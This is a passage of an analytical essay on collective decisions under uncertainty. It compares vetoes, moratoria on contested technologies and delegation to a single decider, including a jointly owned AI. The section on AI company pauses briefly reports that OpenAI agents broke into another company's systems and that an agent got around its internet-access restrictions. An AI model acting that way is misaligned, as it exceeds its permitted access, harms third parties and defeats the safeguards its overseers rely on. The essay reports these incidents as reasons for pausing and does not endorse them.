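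People who choose their own decision rule seem to dislike unanimity. Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025), in *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, tested a model from a 1962 book by James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. In that model, a stricter rule reduces the harm a decision does to those who oppose it, but increases the time and effort needed to reach agreement. A group should choose the rule that minimises the sum of the two.

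Seventeen five-person groups of students and other recruits played nine rounds. In each round, they first chose how many votes a decision would need, from one to five, and then had to agree on a point on a grid. Each member had a different favourite point and lost between 10 and 50 cents for every unit of distance from it. Each vote the proposer collected cost the group between 50 cents and two dollars. When distance was cheap and votes were expensive, participants asked for 2.18 votes on average. When distance was expensive and votes were cheap, they asked for 3.66. No group chose unanimity in any round, and groups earned less on average under rules that required more votes.

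This is good evidence that people adjust the rule to the stakes, but it doesn't help much in deciding how strict a rule the five powers should choose. The participants wanted different things, whereas the five powers want the same thing and disagree about the facts. Hoffer and Niederjohn also deliberately ruled out delay, and a group that failed to agree earned nothing for the round. Unanimity looks least attractive under those conditions.

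### Vetoes in diplomacy

Five members of the United Nations Security Council have a veto: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A resolution on anything other than procedure needs nine votes from the fifteen members and no veto. Bostrom and colleagues use the Council as their main modern example of spoiling. In the Council's early years, the Soviet Union often used its veto to block new members from joining the United Nations. Later, the United States blocked resolutions criticising Israel, and Russia and China blocked resolutions on the war in Syria.

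When the United States vetoed a resolution against Israeli settlements in 2011, it argued that the text would obstruct peace talks. A veto may reflect a sincere estimate of the resolution's value, a national interest or a bargaining position, so the five-power figures for consensus do not predict how often the real Security Council blocks good resolutions.

The permanent members can soften the rule by abstaining, because by long practice an abstention does not count as a veto. A government with mild doubts can therefore let a resolution pass without endorsing it. Diplomats usually mean something similar by "consensus". Under the World Trade Organization's founding agreement, for example, members decide by consensus if nobody present formally objects, whereas strict unanimity would require every member to agree explicitly.

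The difference is large when many governments are unsure. If each of the five powers stays silent about mild doubts and objects only when its estimate falls below −1.14, the results match those of strategic voting with numerical estimates. Diplomatic custom can therefore produce much of the benefit of a difficult calculation. But the result depends on why governments stay silent. If objecting has such serious consequences for a power that it objects only when its estimate is below −2, a harmful initiative put to the five draws no objection 42.2% of the time. A government that depends on the proposer for trade or protection may stay silent at an even lower estimate, and its silence is then poor evidence that it sees no harm.

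A veto also preserves only the outcome that applies when the members fail to agree. If five powers need consensus to permit an initiative, one doubter can stop it, but if they need consensus to ban it, each remains free to act unless all five judge it harmful. A ban on the harmful initiative then fails 57.8% of the time, and each time at least one power wants to go ahead. A ban that expires unless all five renew it has the same weakness at every renewal.

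## Moratoria on contested technologies

A moratorium is an agreement to hold back from an activity for a set time or until certain conditions are met. It can help even if everyone decides alone afterwards, provided the evidence improves in the meantime. If a pause halves the standard deviation of the errors in the five-power case, the chance that at least one naive power takes the harmful initiative falls from 57.8% to 10.9%. If good and harmful initiatives are equally likely, the pause is worthwhile as long as waiting loses less than about 47% of a good initiative's value.

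That calculation assumes that all five powers stop and use the time to learn. Scientists and governments have tried moratoria on several technologies, with very different results.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s molecular biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy this recombinant DNA inside bacteria. They usually used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, so an altered strain might carry dangerous genes out of the laboratory.

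According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, a colleague of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg worried that genes from a tumour virus might get into *E. coli*, and Berg stopped his experiment because he couldn't be certain that he and his staff were safe. There was not yet any agreement to stop such work, and other laboratories carried on. By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it worked.

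The collective pause came a year later, in July 1974, when Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists worldwide to join them in deferring two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other linked DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The eleven signatories conceded that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated, and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. They also proposed an international meeting early the next year to review the evidence.

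Cohen and Boyer both signed the request, so it came from people who were giving up their own experiments. It was not binding, so any laboratory could have resumed work. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine the pause was "universally observed".

The moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, describes how the group reached its decision. The organisers invited people who were doing or planning such research, along with other experts. Of the 155 participants, 83 came from American institutions, 51 from foreign ones and 21 from the news media. The organisers drafted a statement on the third evening. The next day, the participants debated it section by section and voted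 on the amended proposals by a show of hands. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could restart under safeguards.

The safeguards that ended the pause also gave scientists an option between banning the research permanently and risking irreversible harm. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment, matched to the estimated risk. At the lowest, researchers could not eat or smoke in the laboratory, and at the highest they worked behind air locks and showered on leaving. The riskier experiments also required bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. These weakened bacteria made an escape much less likely to spread, so scientists could learn from small mistakes. Some work remained off limits, including experiments with DNA from highly dangerous organisms.

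In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into guidelines. Congress passed no law, but the NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold money from anyone who disobeyed. Within a few years, experience suggested that the dangers were minimal, and the NIH could amend the guidelines accordingly.

The scientists at Asilomar, a favourite precedent for self-regulation, had an authority above them. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, writes that they adopted their own rules because they feared that the federal government would impose harsher ones. They were also lucky with the timing. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to discover that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly taken out a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if this had come out, people would have seen the exercise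 as a get-rich-quick scheme.

The claim that everyone observed the pause also depends on what outsiders could see. The Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme. The three respected scientists it sent to Asilomar hid their links to that work, according to the South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists came together to set biosafety standards at Asilomar* (2025). Neither account describes a Soviet breach during those seven months, but no one else at the meeting could have seen a breach inside a secret programme.

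In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) objects to scientific self-regulation itself, arguing that it may win public acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy for a while but has eventually produced distrust. Most of the voters at Asilomar wanted to do the experiments, and the public, which would have shared the risk, had no vote.

### Heritable genome editing

Forty years later, Berg and his fellow organiser David Baltimore faced a similar question about editing human embryos. Such edits pass to the person's descendants. In 2015 the science academies of the United States, Britain and China hosted a summit. Its twelve organisers, who included both men, concluded in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015) that any clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus" in favour. Laboratory research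 could continue, but edited embryos were not to be used to start a pregnancy.

The 2015 summit statement on human germline editing was much weaker than the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research. The organisers made clinical use conditional on a broad societal consensus, but did not define that consensus or say who would judge whether it existed. They wanted clinical use "revisited on a regular basis" but set no date, and they acknowledged that each nation kept the authority to decide for itself. The academies that convened the summit also lacked the NIH's control over funding. The main editing tool, CRISPR-Cas9, was spreading to laboratories around the world, which meant that many people could attempt germline editing.

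In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls from embryos that he said he had edited to resist HIV. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), issued that month, recalled the first summit's 2015 position that it would be irresponsible to proceed yet with clinical use of such editing. Other scientists condemned He, partly because CRISPR-Cas9 can cause large unintended changes in an embryo's DNA. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The punishment may have discouraged imitators, but it came too late to prevent the births.

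It is hard to say whether He Jiankui misjudged the common good or mainly wanted to be first. Either way, everyone else's restraint offered no protection, as the model predicts when one actor is enough to bring about the outcome.

The agreement has since come under more pressure. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT, 2025) and two partner organisations called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable human genome editing, which has no legal force, according to BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*. They repeated the call that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), after reports of commercial efforts to normalise the practice.

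National law is the stronger constraint on heritable genome editing. Hunt (2026), in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, counts seventy countries whose laws treat editing for reproduction as too dangerous. It is illegal in the United States, yet two American startups, Origin Genomics and Preventive, are working towards it. In NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), Origin's chief executive, Cathy Tie, says it may be time to reconsider the ban. An earlier company she co-founded closed in March 2026, which Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* attributes to a dispute between its founders. National rules can also change. South Africa's research ethics council withdrew a section on heritable editing from its guidelines in 2025 after experts and patient advocates raised concerns, and Wits University's *South Africa weighs the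 science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) reports that a wider consultation has begun.

As embryo editing becomes safer, someone may be more likely to try it before it is safe enough to use. More actors are tempted by a mildly harmful initiative than by a clearly harmful one, as in the five-power case. Hunt describes two studies of base editing, a newer method that changes one letter of DNA at a time and seems to cause far less damage to chromosomes. But some embryos had the edit in only some of their cells, and both teams found unintended changes elsewhere.

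Contained trials made Asilomar's solution possible, but they aren't available here either. As the ethicist Laurie Zoloth told Hunt, nobody can test a pregnancy without an actual pregnancy and a child.

### Horsepox and the missing procedure

In January 2018 David Evans of the University of Alberta and his colleagues published a method for building the horsepox virus from scratch. Horsepox doesn't infect people, but it is closely related to smallpox, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century before the world eradicated it. *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (Inglesby 2018) argues that the method lowered the technical barriers to making smallpox.

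Smallpox itself is under tighter control than any other pathogen. Only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, officially hold it, and research on it requires permission from a committee of the World Health Organization. Evans sat on that committee, but his team did not ask for its approval, and the committee learned of the work only after the team had finished. The team got approval from the university's biosafety officers, though Inglesby points out that such officers look for accidents that could infect staff or neighbours, whereas the main danger here was that published instructions could help someone anywhere in the world.

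A wider review might have made the experiment unnecessary. The researchers wanted a better smallpox vaccine, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later said it would have shared its own horsepox strain. The team also wanted to show that synthesis was possible. Inglesby rejects this reason because it would justify creating any new danger to prove that it exists.

The journal had the last opportunity to stop the method from spreading. Several scientists and public health experts wrote to advise against publication, but the publisher's internal committee approved it. Inglesby adds that refusals by other journals would not have been enough, since authors can keep submitting until one accepts.

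Gregory Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether the synthesis of horsepox was a case of the unilateralist's curse. The structure fits, since one team could act and one journal could publish. It is less certain that the result was harmful. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus*, concluded that such experiments would remain difficult even after publication, which limits misuse by some malicious groups. Commercial interest is a further complication, because Tonix Pharmaceuticals had funded the work. In January 2020 Tonix announced that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. Koblentz (2020), in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*, observed that no one seemed to notice, which illustrates how a first breach can become normal practice when there is no collective procedure.

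### Geoengineering

Governments have agreed to limit geoengineering, but the agreement is nonbinding. At a 2010 meeting in Nagoya, Japan, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, which include almost every country except the United States, reached a decision by consensus. They agreed that no climate-related geoengineering that might affect biodiversity should take place without an adequate scientific basis and proper consideration of the risks. They exempted small, controlled studies. The decision only invites governments to follow this guidance, so a country can depart from it without leaving the treaty.

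The rules on ocean fertilisation are more specific. This method adds iron to seawater so that plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide. In 2008 the parties to the London Convention and its Protocol, the treaties on dumping waste at sea, resolved to allow it only for legitimate research. In 2012 a Canadian venture spread about 100 tonnes of an iron compound in the Pacific, hoping to restore salmon and sell carbon credits.

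In response, the parties to the London Protocol easily adopted a binding amendment in 2013, but it takes effect only after two-thirds of them accept it. More than a decade later, only a handful had done so. The others' delay was enough to keep it out of force, so no government had to object openly.

Private actors have also challenged the restraint on releasing sunlight-reflecting particles. In 2022 an American startup, Make Sunsets, launched balloons in Mexico that carried sulphur dioxide, and the Mexican government then announced that it would prohibit such experiments. The amounts were far too small to affect the climate. No government has attempted the large release that Bostrom and colleagues imagine, but no government capable of one has shown a strong desire to attempt it.

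### Whaling

Whaling is a harder test because some governments wanted to continue. In 1982 the members of the International Whaling Commission voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. They needed three-quarters of the votes cast for or against, so the proposal would have failed if two supporters had voted against it. The members also agreed to carry out a full assessment and consider changing the limits by 1990.

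The treaty lets any member opt out of such a decision by objecting within a fixed period. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected. Peru later withdrew its objection, and Japan withdrew its own after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. Norway kept its objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the Commission in 1992, rejoined ten years later with a reservation, and resumed commercial whaling in 2006. Japan kept catching whales under an exemption for scientific research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme didn't qualify, and in 2019 Japan left the Commission and openly resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

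A right to object would make a vote useless in the five-power case, because every power that favoured the harmful initiative could exempt itself. The whaling moratorium also allows objections but has worked much better, because the harm from whaling accumulates with each catch. The few countries that persist in whaling kill far fewer whales than all the former fleets did together, whereas a single release of a dangerous virus could cause a catastrophe.

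The moratorium has also outlasted its planned review. Setting commercial limits above zero takes three-quarters of the votes, the same majority that the ban only narrowly reached, so the ban is hard to lift. Governments considering a moratorium therefore have reason to worry that a temporary pause will become permanent, and those that expect this may object at the start.

### Deep-sea mining

The International Seabed Authority, which has about 170 members, controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Companies have explored for metals there, but the Authority has not yet approved commercial extraction. Its 36-member Council must adopt the mining regulations by consensus, so a single member can delay them. About forty governments favour a moratorium or a precautionary pause, and they have not needed to win a vote to prevent mining from starting.

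This restraint is less secure than it looks. In 2021, the Pacific state of Nauru invoked a clause that gave the Council two years to finish the regulations. The Council missed the deadline, and its members still disagree about how to handle an application without regulations. If the Authority's technical commission recommends a project, the Council must approve it unless at least two-thirds of the members voting reject it, including a majority in each voting group. One country can hold up the general rules, but it would need many allies to stop a recommended project.

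The International Seabed Authority does not bind the United States, which never joined the treaty that created it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under a 1980 American law, including permits for international waters. Within days The Metals Company, which had previously worked through the Authority with Nauru's sponsorship, applied under the American law. A mining company can therefore seek out the government that views its project most favourably.

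### Pauses by AI companies

AI companies have so far paused alone or called for others to join them. Anthropic's safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

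Critics can fairly call this a broken promise, but a pause by one developer offers little protection against the curse. With four powers instead of five, someone still takes the harmful initiative about half the time. The power most likely to withdraw is the one with the lowest estimate of the initiative's value, and its withdrawal doesn't change the outcome, because the highest estimate stays the same. A developer's pause may still prevent accidents with its own models.

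OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were voluntary. *Path to Astra*, published that September, describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training in August and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. Both followed a July break-in by OpenAI's agents into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. These pauses must have been expensive, so companies will sometimes stop work even at a real loss. But OpenAI decided when to stop and when to restart, and no rival had to follow.

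The *Pacing the Frontier* letter called for a common pace in July 2026. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

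The first step was the easiest, because a company can take it alone. The other two require rivals and governments to accept limits and to believe that others are keeping to them. On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. President Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

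### Why some pauses last

Four conditions seem to help a moratorium: few actors, visible activity, a low cost of waiting and a planned review.

| Case | Who could act | Visibility | Cost of waiting | Planned review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Some specialist laboratories | High, except for secret work | A few months of research | Within a year | No known breach |
| Heritable editing | Many laboratories | Low until someone announces a birth | Low for most families, who have alternatives | No date | Breach in 2018 |
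| Geoengineering | Few at scale, many in small trials | High at scale | Low so far | No date | Small breaches |
| Whaling | A few fleets | High | Lost income for an industry | By 1990 | Objections and departures |
| Deep-sea mining | A few companies | High | Delayed profits and supplies of metals | No date | National route outside the Authority |
| Advanced AI | A few developers | Low inside companies | High if rivals continue | No common date | Pauses by single companies |

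Only the recombinant DNA pause met all four conditions. The whaling moratorium met three, but it imposed a large loss on a few countries, and they looked for ways to avoid it. This suggests that the size of the loss from waiting matters a great deal. But we can't tell from one clear success which condition was essential, and the scientists of 1974 also had a powerful funder and a safer way to continue their work.

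AI developers resemble whaling countries more than the scientists at Asilomar. They are few, but they lose a lot by waiting, and a training run is harder for outsiders to see than a whaling ship. A pause with a fixed end and a clear research task would reduce these losses, but it would not make training runs easier to see.

The record may also make moratoria look more effective than they are, because the ones that last may be those that nobody much wanted to break. The table gives the chance that none of the five powers acts if a moratorium has no effect on them, and if it halves each one's chance of acting.

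| Each power's chance of acting without a moratorium | Nobody acts if the moratorium has no effect | Nobody acts if it halves each chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90.4% | 95.1% |
| 15.9% | 42.2% | 66.1% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 23.7% |

If each power has only a 2% chance of acting, the moratorium will probably survive whether or not it works, so its survival raises the odds that it works by only 5%. If the chance is 50%, survival raises those odds more than sevenfold. The absence of large-scale geoengineering is therefore weak evidence that the 2010 decision works. Whaling and deep-sea mining are more informative because some governments clearly wanted to go ahead, and in both cases they found a lawful way out of the moratorium or claimed to have one.

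## Delegation to a single decider

A moratorium leaves each power free to decide for itself once the pause ends. The powers could instead agree beforehand that a single decider, whether a person, a body or an AI system, will settle the question for all of them.

Even an arbitrary choice of decider removes the group's bias. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a norm that the tallest member decides alone. Height is unrelated to optimism, so that member's estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. In the five-power case, the harmful initiative still goes ahead 15.9% of the time, but the expected loss from it falls from 0.58 to 0.16, compared with 0.08 under the Bayesian threshold. Bostrom and colleagues say the norm nearly matches the threshold. That is fair for harmful initiatives, but the norm blocks three times as many good ones as the threshold does.

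The norm works only if the choice of decider is unrelated to the estimates. If the five powers hand the decision to whoever wants it most, they will probably choose the power with the highest estimate, and the harmful initiative will again go ahead 57.8% of the time. If only two powers compete for the role and the keener one wins, it will go ahead 29.2% of the time. A lottery would avoid this problem. But Bostrom and colleagues think a norm as arbitrary as choosing by height is very unlikely to win wide acceptance, and choosing by height offers no protection if the tallest member is biased or mistaken.

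### How accurate the decider must be

An arbitrary power approves the harmful initiative five times as often as a majority of the five would, so the powers need a decider with better judgment than their own. If the decider's errors are normal with standard deviation s, it approves the harmful initiative with probability

1 − F(1 / s)

This probability equals the majority's 3.1% when s, the standard deviation of the decider's error, is 0.54, compared with 1 for each power. Averaging n independent estimates divides the standard deviation by the square root of n, so the decider needs about as much evidence as three and a half powers combined to match the majority.

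| Vote the decider has to match | Harmful initiative goes ahead | Standard deviation the decider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 3, independent errors | 6.8% | 0.67 |
| Majority of 5, independent errors | 3.1% | 0.54 |
| Majority of 9, independent errors | 0.7% | 0.41 |
| Majority of 5, errors correlated at 0.5 | 10.6% | 0.80 |

Delegation looks more attractive in the last row. Voting helps powers less when they share many of their errors, so a decider only slightly better than they are can replace the vote.

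A decider that is one of the five powers must meet a higher standard, because the vote would also benefit from its judgment. It should decide alone only if its standard deviation is below about 0.47.

These figures assume that the decider is unbiased. If a decider whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.54 also overrates every initiative by half a unit, it approves the harmful one 17.5% of the time, more often than an unbiased power chosen by height would. The same bias in one of five voters would raise the majority's error rate only from 3.1% to 4.7%.

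### Speed, secrecy and capture

A single decider can act while five governments are still arranging a vote. Suppose that delay reduces the value of a good initiative but not the damage from a harmful one. If organising the vote would reduce a good initiative's value by more than about 26%, the governments do better to choose any one of them to decide immediately. Delegation also helps when the evidence is dangerous, because only one body has to see it.

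A single decider gives anyone who wants the initiative only one target to bribe, threaten or hack. If a decider who is otherwise as accurate as the majority has a 5% chance of being captured, the harmful initiative goes ahead 7.9% of the time. If each of five voters had the same independent 5% chance of capture, a majority would approve it 5.8% of the time. The gap is modest, but 5% is probably too low for the decider, because capturing the decider is worth far more than capturing one voter.

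The powers may also be unable to revoke the delegation. A decider with a permanent mandate can repeat the same mistake in every later case, and the powers may notice the pattern only when they can no longer remove the decider. They could reduce this risk by delaying each approval long enough for three of the five powers to overrule it. If their errors are independent of the decider's, the harmful initiative then goes ahead only 0.1% of the time and the good one 93.9%. When harm and gain are equal, the average payoff stays at +0.47, because the good initiatives lost offset the harmful ones prevented. When the harm is ten times the gain, the payoff rises from +0.33 to +0.46. But the powers would have to assess each initiative themselves, which gives up some of the speed and secrecy that made delegation attractive.

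### Limiting the decider's discretion

The economic theory of when to limit a delegate begins with Bengt Holmström's *On The Theory of Delegation*. In his model, a principal gives a decision to an agent who knows more but wants something different. The principal can't pay the agent to behave well and can only choose which decisions to allow.

Suppose that the powers have to choose the scale of a geoengineering programme. The best scale is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the loss is the square of the distance from it. The decider knows the best scale, but always wants to exceed it by an amount b. With full discretion, the average loss is b². If the powers instead forbid anything above a cap, the best cap is 1 − b, and the average loss is

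b² − (4/3)b³

The powers could also keep the decision and treat the expert as an adviser, an arrangement Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed in 1982. An adviser who wants a larger programme has reason to exaggerate. Because the powers know this, they can believe only vague reports such as "high" or "low", and if the adviser's bias is large enough, they can't believe any report.

| Bias b | Loss if powers decide alone | Loss with the best believable advice | Loss with full discretion | Loss with a cap at 1 − b |
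|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

When the decider's bias is small, the powers should give it nearly full discretion, because they would lose more by not using its knowledge than they lose from its bias. At a bias of 0.3, full discretion is worse for them than deciding without that knowledge, but delegating with a cap is still better than not delegating. Above 0.5, they should decide for themselves.

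A yes-or-no initiative has no scale to cap, but the powers can limit which kinds of initiative the decider may approve. For example, they could let the decider approve steps that the powers can undo and reserve irreversible ones for a vote.

Another option is a quota. Frankel (2011), in *Aligned Delegation*, studied a principal who delegates many decisions to an agent whose preferences the principal doesn't know. The principal can protect itself against the worst possible agent with quotas, budgets or a requirement to rank the options, and all types of agent then behave as if they shared the principal's preferences. Suppose half of a long series of initiatives are good, and the decider that overrates every initiative by half a unit may approve only half of them. It will choose the ones it rates highest. Because its bias raises every estimate equally, the ranking doesn't change, and harmful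 initiatives go ahead about 3.1% of the time instead of 17.5%. But a quota doesn't help with a single, unprecedented initiative, because there is nothing to rank it against.

*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) proves that a principal can be worse off when a biased decider becomes better informed, in particular when public evidence favours the option the decider likes less. Suppose public evidence gives an initiative a 30% chance of being good. With equal stakes, the powers would approve only if that chance exceeded 50%, but the decider would approve at 40%.

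| Accuracy of the decider's private evidence | Chance the initiative is good after a favourable report | What the decider does | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39% | Always refuses | 0 |
| 65% | 44% | Approves after a favourable report | −0.05 |
| 80% | 63% | Approves after a favourable report | +0.10 |

At 65%, the decider knows enough to act on its own preferences but not enough to act well by the powers' standards. Governments that judge a decider only by its forecasting record could miss this problem. According to the same paper, closer alignment never makes the principal worse off.

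Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole argued in 1997 that the right to decide may not bring control. They called the right formal authority and the control real authority, which belongs to whoever has the information. An agent that expects to get its way has more reason to investigate, so a principal may gain by giving up the right to overrule it. But a decider that relies on one power's laboratories for its evidence may hold only formal authority, while that power effectively decides for all five.

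### The Beagle Channel award

All of this assumes that the powers obey the decider. Argentina and Chile tested that assumption in a dispute over Picton, Nueva and Lennox, three small islands south of Tierra del Fuego whose ownership could bring rights over a large area of ocean. In 1971 the two countries agreed to let a court of five judges decide who owned the islands.

Argentina and Chile had taken decades to agree on a decider. A treaty of 1902 provided for arbitration by the British Crown, but five attempts to submit the dispute to arbitration failed between 1915 and 1964, according to Laudy, in *The Vatican Mediation of the Beagle Channel Dispute*. The United Nations' *Dispute between Argentina and Chile concerning the Beagle Channel* (1977) reproduces the agreement that finally succeeded. The agreement restricted the court to a six-cornered area defined by coordinates and required it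 to apply international law. The Crown could ratify or reject the court's decision but, as Laudy explains, could not modify it. The award would bind both countries, with no appeal except as the 1902 treaty allowed.

In May 1977 the British government announced that all three islands belonged to Chile. The two countries had nine months to carry out the award. Argentina declared it void in January 1978, as that period was ending.

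In its *Declaración de Nulidad Argentina al Laudo de su Majestad Británica de 1977* (1978), the Government of Argentina accused the court of misstating Argentina's case, contradicting itself and making errors of geography and history. It also objected that the court had given opinions on matters outside its remit, including islands further south and the Strait of Magellan. Argentina had an obvious interest in finding faults, but Laudy too describes the provisions on the Strait as apparently superfluous. Limits on a decider's discretion can reassure the parties before a ruling, but they also give the loser a respectable reason to disobey it.

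Chile had no way to enforce the award. It proposed taking the dispute to the International Court of Justice, and Argentina unofficially replied that it would treat this as grounds for war. By one report, Argentina set its invasion of the islands for 22 December 1978 and postponed it by a day because of bad weather. On the 23rd, Pope John Paul II told both governments that he was sending an envoy. The envoy, Cardinal Antonio Samoré, got both governments to agree in January 1979 to renounce force and accept papal mediation. Every negotiator Laudy interviewed believed that the two countries would otherwise have gone to war.

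The Pope had less formal authority than the court, because either side could refuse his proposals. But both countries were overwhelmingly Catholic, and Chile had wanted a mediator whom Argentina couldn't ignore. In December 1980 he proposed that Chile keep the islands and that the two countries share the resources of a large area of sea. Chile accepted, while Argentina never formally replied. Argentina never seriously considered accepting, but it didn't dare to reject the proposal outright, so the talks continued.

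Argentina and Chile reached a settlement only after Argentina's government changed. Its military rulers lost the Falklands War in 1982, and an elected president, Raúl Alfonsín, took office in December 1983 promising to end the dispute. The *Treaty of peace and friendship* (1984), which Chile registered with the United Nations the next year, made the boundary final. Chile kept the islands but accepted a relatively narrow territorial sea. The court could not have made this trade between land and sea, because it had only a narrow legal question to decide.

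The award was of some use, since it strengthened Chile's refusal to give up any island, and Chile kept them all. But that refusal also made a compromise harder, and the award nearly caused the war that arbitration was supposed to prevent.

Argentina and Chile wanted different things, so the case is evidence about compliance rather than about how well a decider judges the common good. Powers with shared values would have less reason to disobey, but one that sincerely believes the decider has made a terrible mistake might still disobey for the common good. Suppose the five powers appoint a decider whose estimates have a standard deviation of 0.54, and each accepts a refusal unless its own estimate exceeds 1. The harmful initiative then goes ahead 13.6% of the time, compared with 3.1% if every power always obeys. A power that disagrees with an approval is in a weaker position, because it cannot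 annul an irreversible step that someone has already taken.

The 1984 treaty included a procedure for future disputes that fixed several weaknesses of the first. If the two countries can't agree on the members of a tribunal, the Swiss government appoints them, so neither country can block the process by disputing who decides. A country that believes a decision rests on a false document or a factual error can ask the tribunal to revise it instead of declaring it null. The tribunal's decisions are binding and final, but the treaty entrusts their implementation to "the honour of the nations" that signed it.

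### A jointly owned AI

Rival powers might find an AI system easier to accept as the decider than one of themselves or another country. They would first have to agree on whose interests and beliefs the system should follow.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, looked for policies that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one owner without being worse for another. An older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi covers owners who have the same beliefs. The AI should add up their interests with fixed weights, which the owners could settle by negotiation. Critch and Russell showed that fixed weights are generally not enough when beliefs differ. The AI has to choose the action that maximises

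w1 × P1 × E1 + w2 × P2 × E2

Here w1 and w2 are the two owners' starting weights. P1 is the probability that the first owner's original beliefs assigned to what the AI has since observed, and E1 is the expected value of the action to that owner, according to the owner's updated beliefs. P2 and E2 are the same for the second owner. Over time, the AI gives more weight to the owner whose beliefs predicted events better.

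Suppose two powers start with equal weights. Each year the AI observes something that the first power had given a probability of 80% and the second 40%. The first power's weight doubles relative to the second's every year, so after three years it is eight times as large and makes up 89% of the total.

Both powers could want this arrangement because each expects to be proved right. In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0, whatever its colour. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. An even split is worth 20 to each. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects a value of 27.

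Critch (2017) published a first version of the result in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, and Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) presented a later one in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*.

The rule's effect on the five powers depends on whether they share the same values. If they do, and differ only in their beliefs, the AI is learning whose beliefs are most accurate, which they should all want from a decider. If their values differ, a power that makes poor predictions also loses influence over the AI's goals, so its people's interests would count for less because its analysts were wrong.

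The loser would also have a reason to leave. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the benefits depend on the owners being willing to uphold the contract after its bets are settled. If Alice sees a green cake and can seize half of it, the bet is worthless and both are back at 20. Argentina did something similar when it lost the arbitration. The powers could guarantee each owner a minimum weight, which would reduce the expected gains but give the loser more reason to stay.

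The theorem also assumes that the owners know one another's beliefs when they create the AI, and that they don't interfere with it afterwards. Rival governments would find it hard to meet either condition.

### The case for and against an AI decider

Critch and Russell's main argument for joint ownership is that it could prevent an arms race. If two nations can't agree on a policy for a shared system, each may race to build its own, with less time to make it safe. Cooperation would be more attractive if shared systems served their owners better than an even compromise does.

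An AI decider could also be more accurate than the powers. It might read all five powers' evidence and reach the 0.54 that a decider needs to match their vote. Using one model instead of a panel may lose little, since the best of the nine models Kohli tested did almost as well alone as all nine did by majority vote. However, the powers would have to know in advance which model was best.

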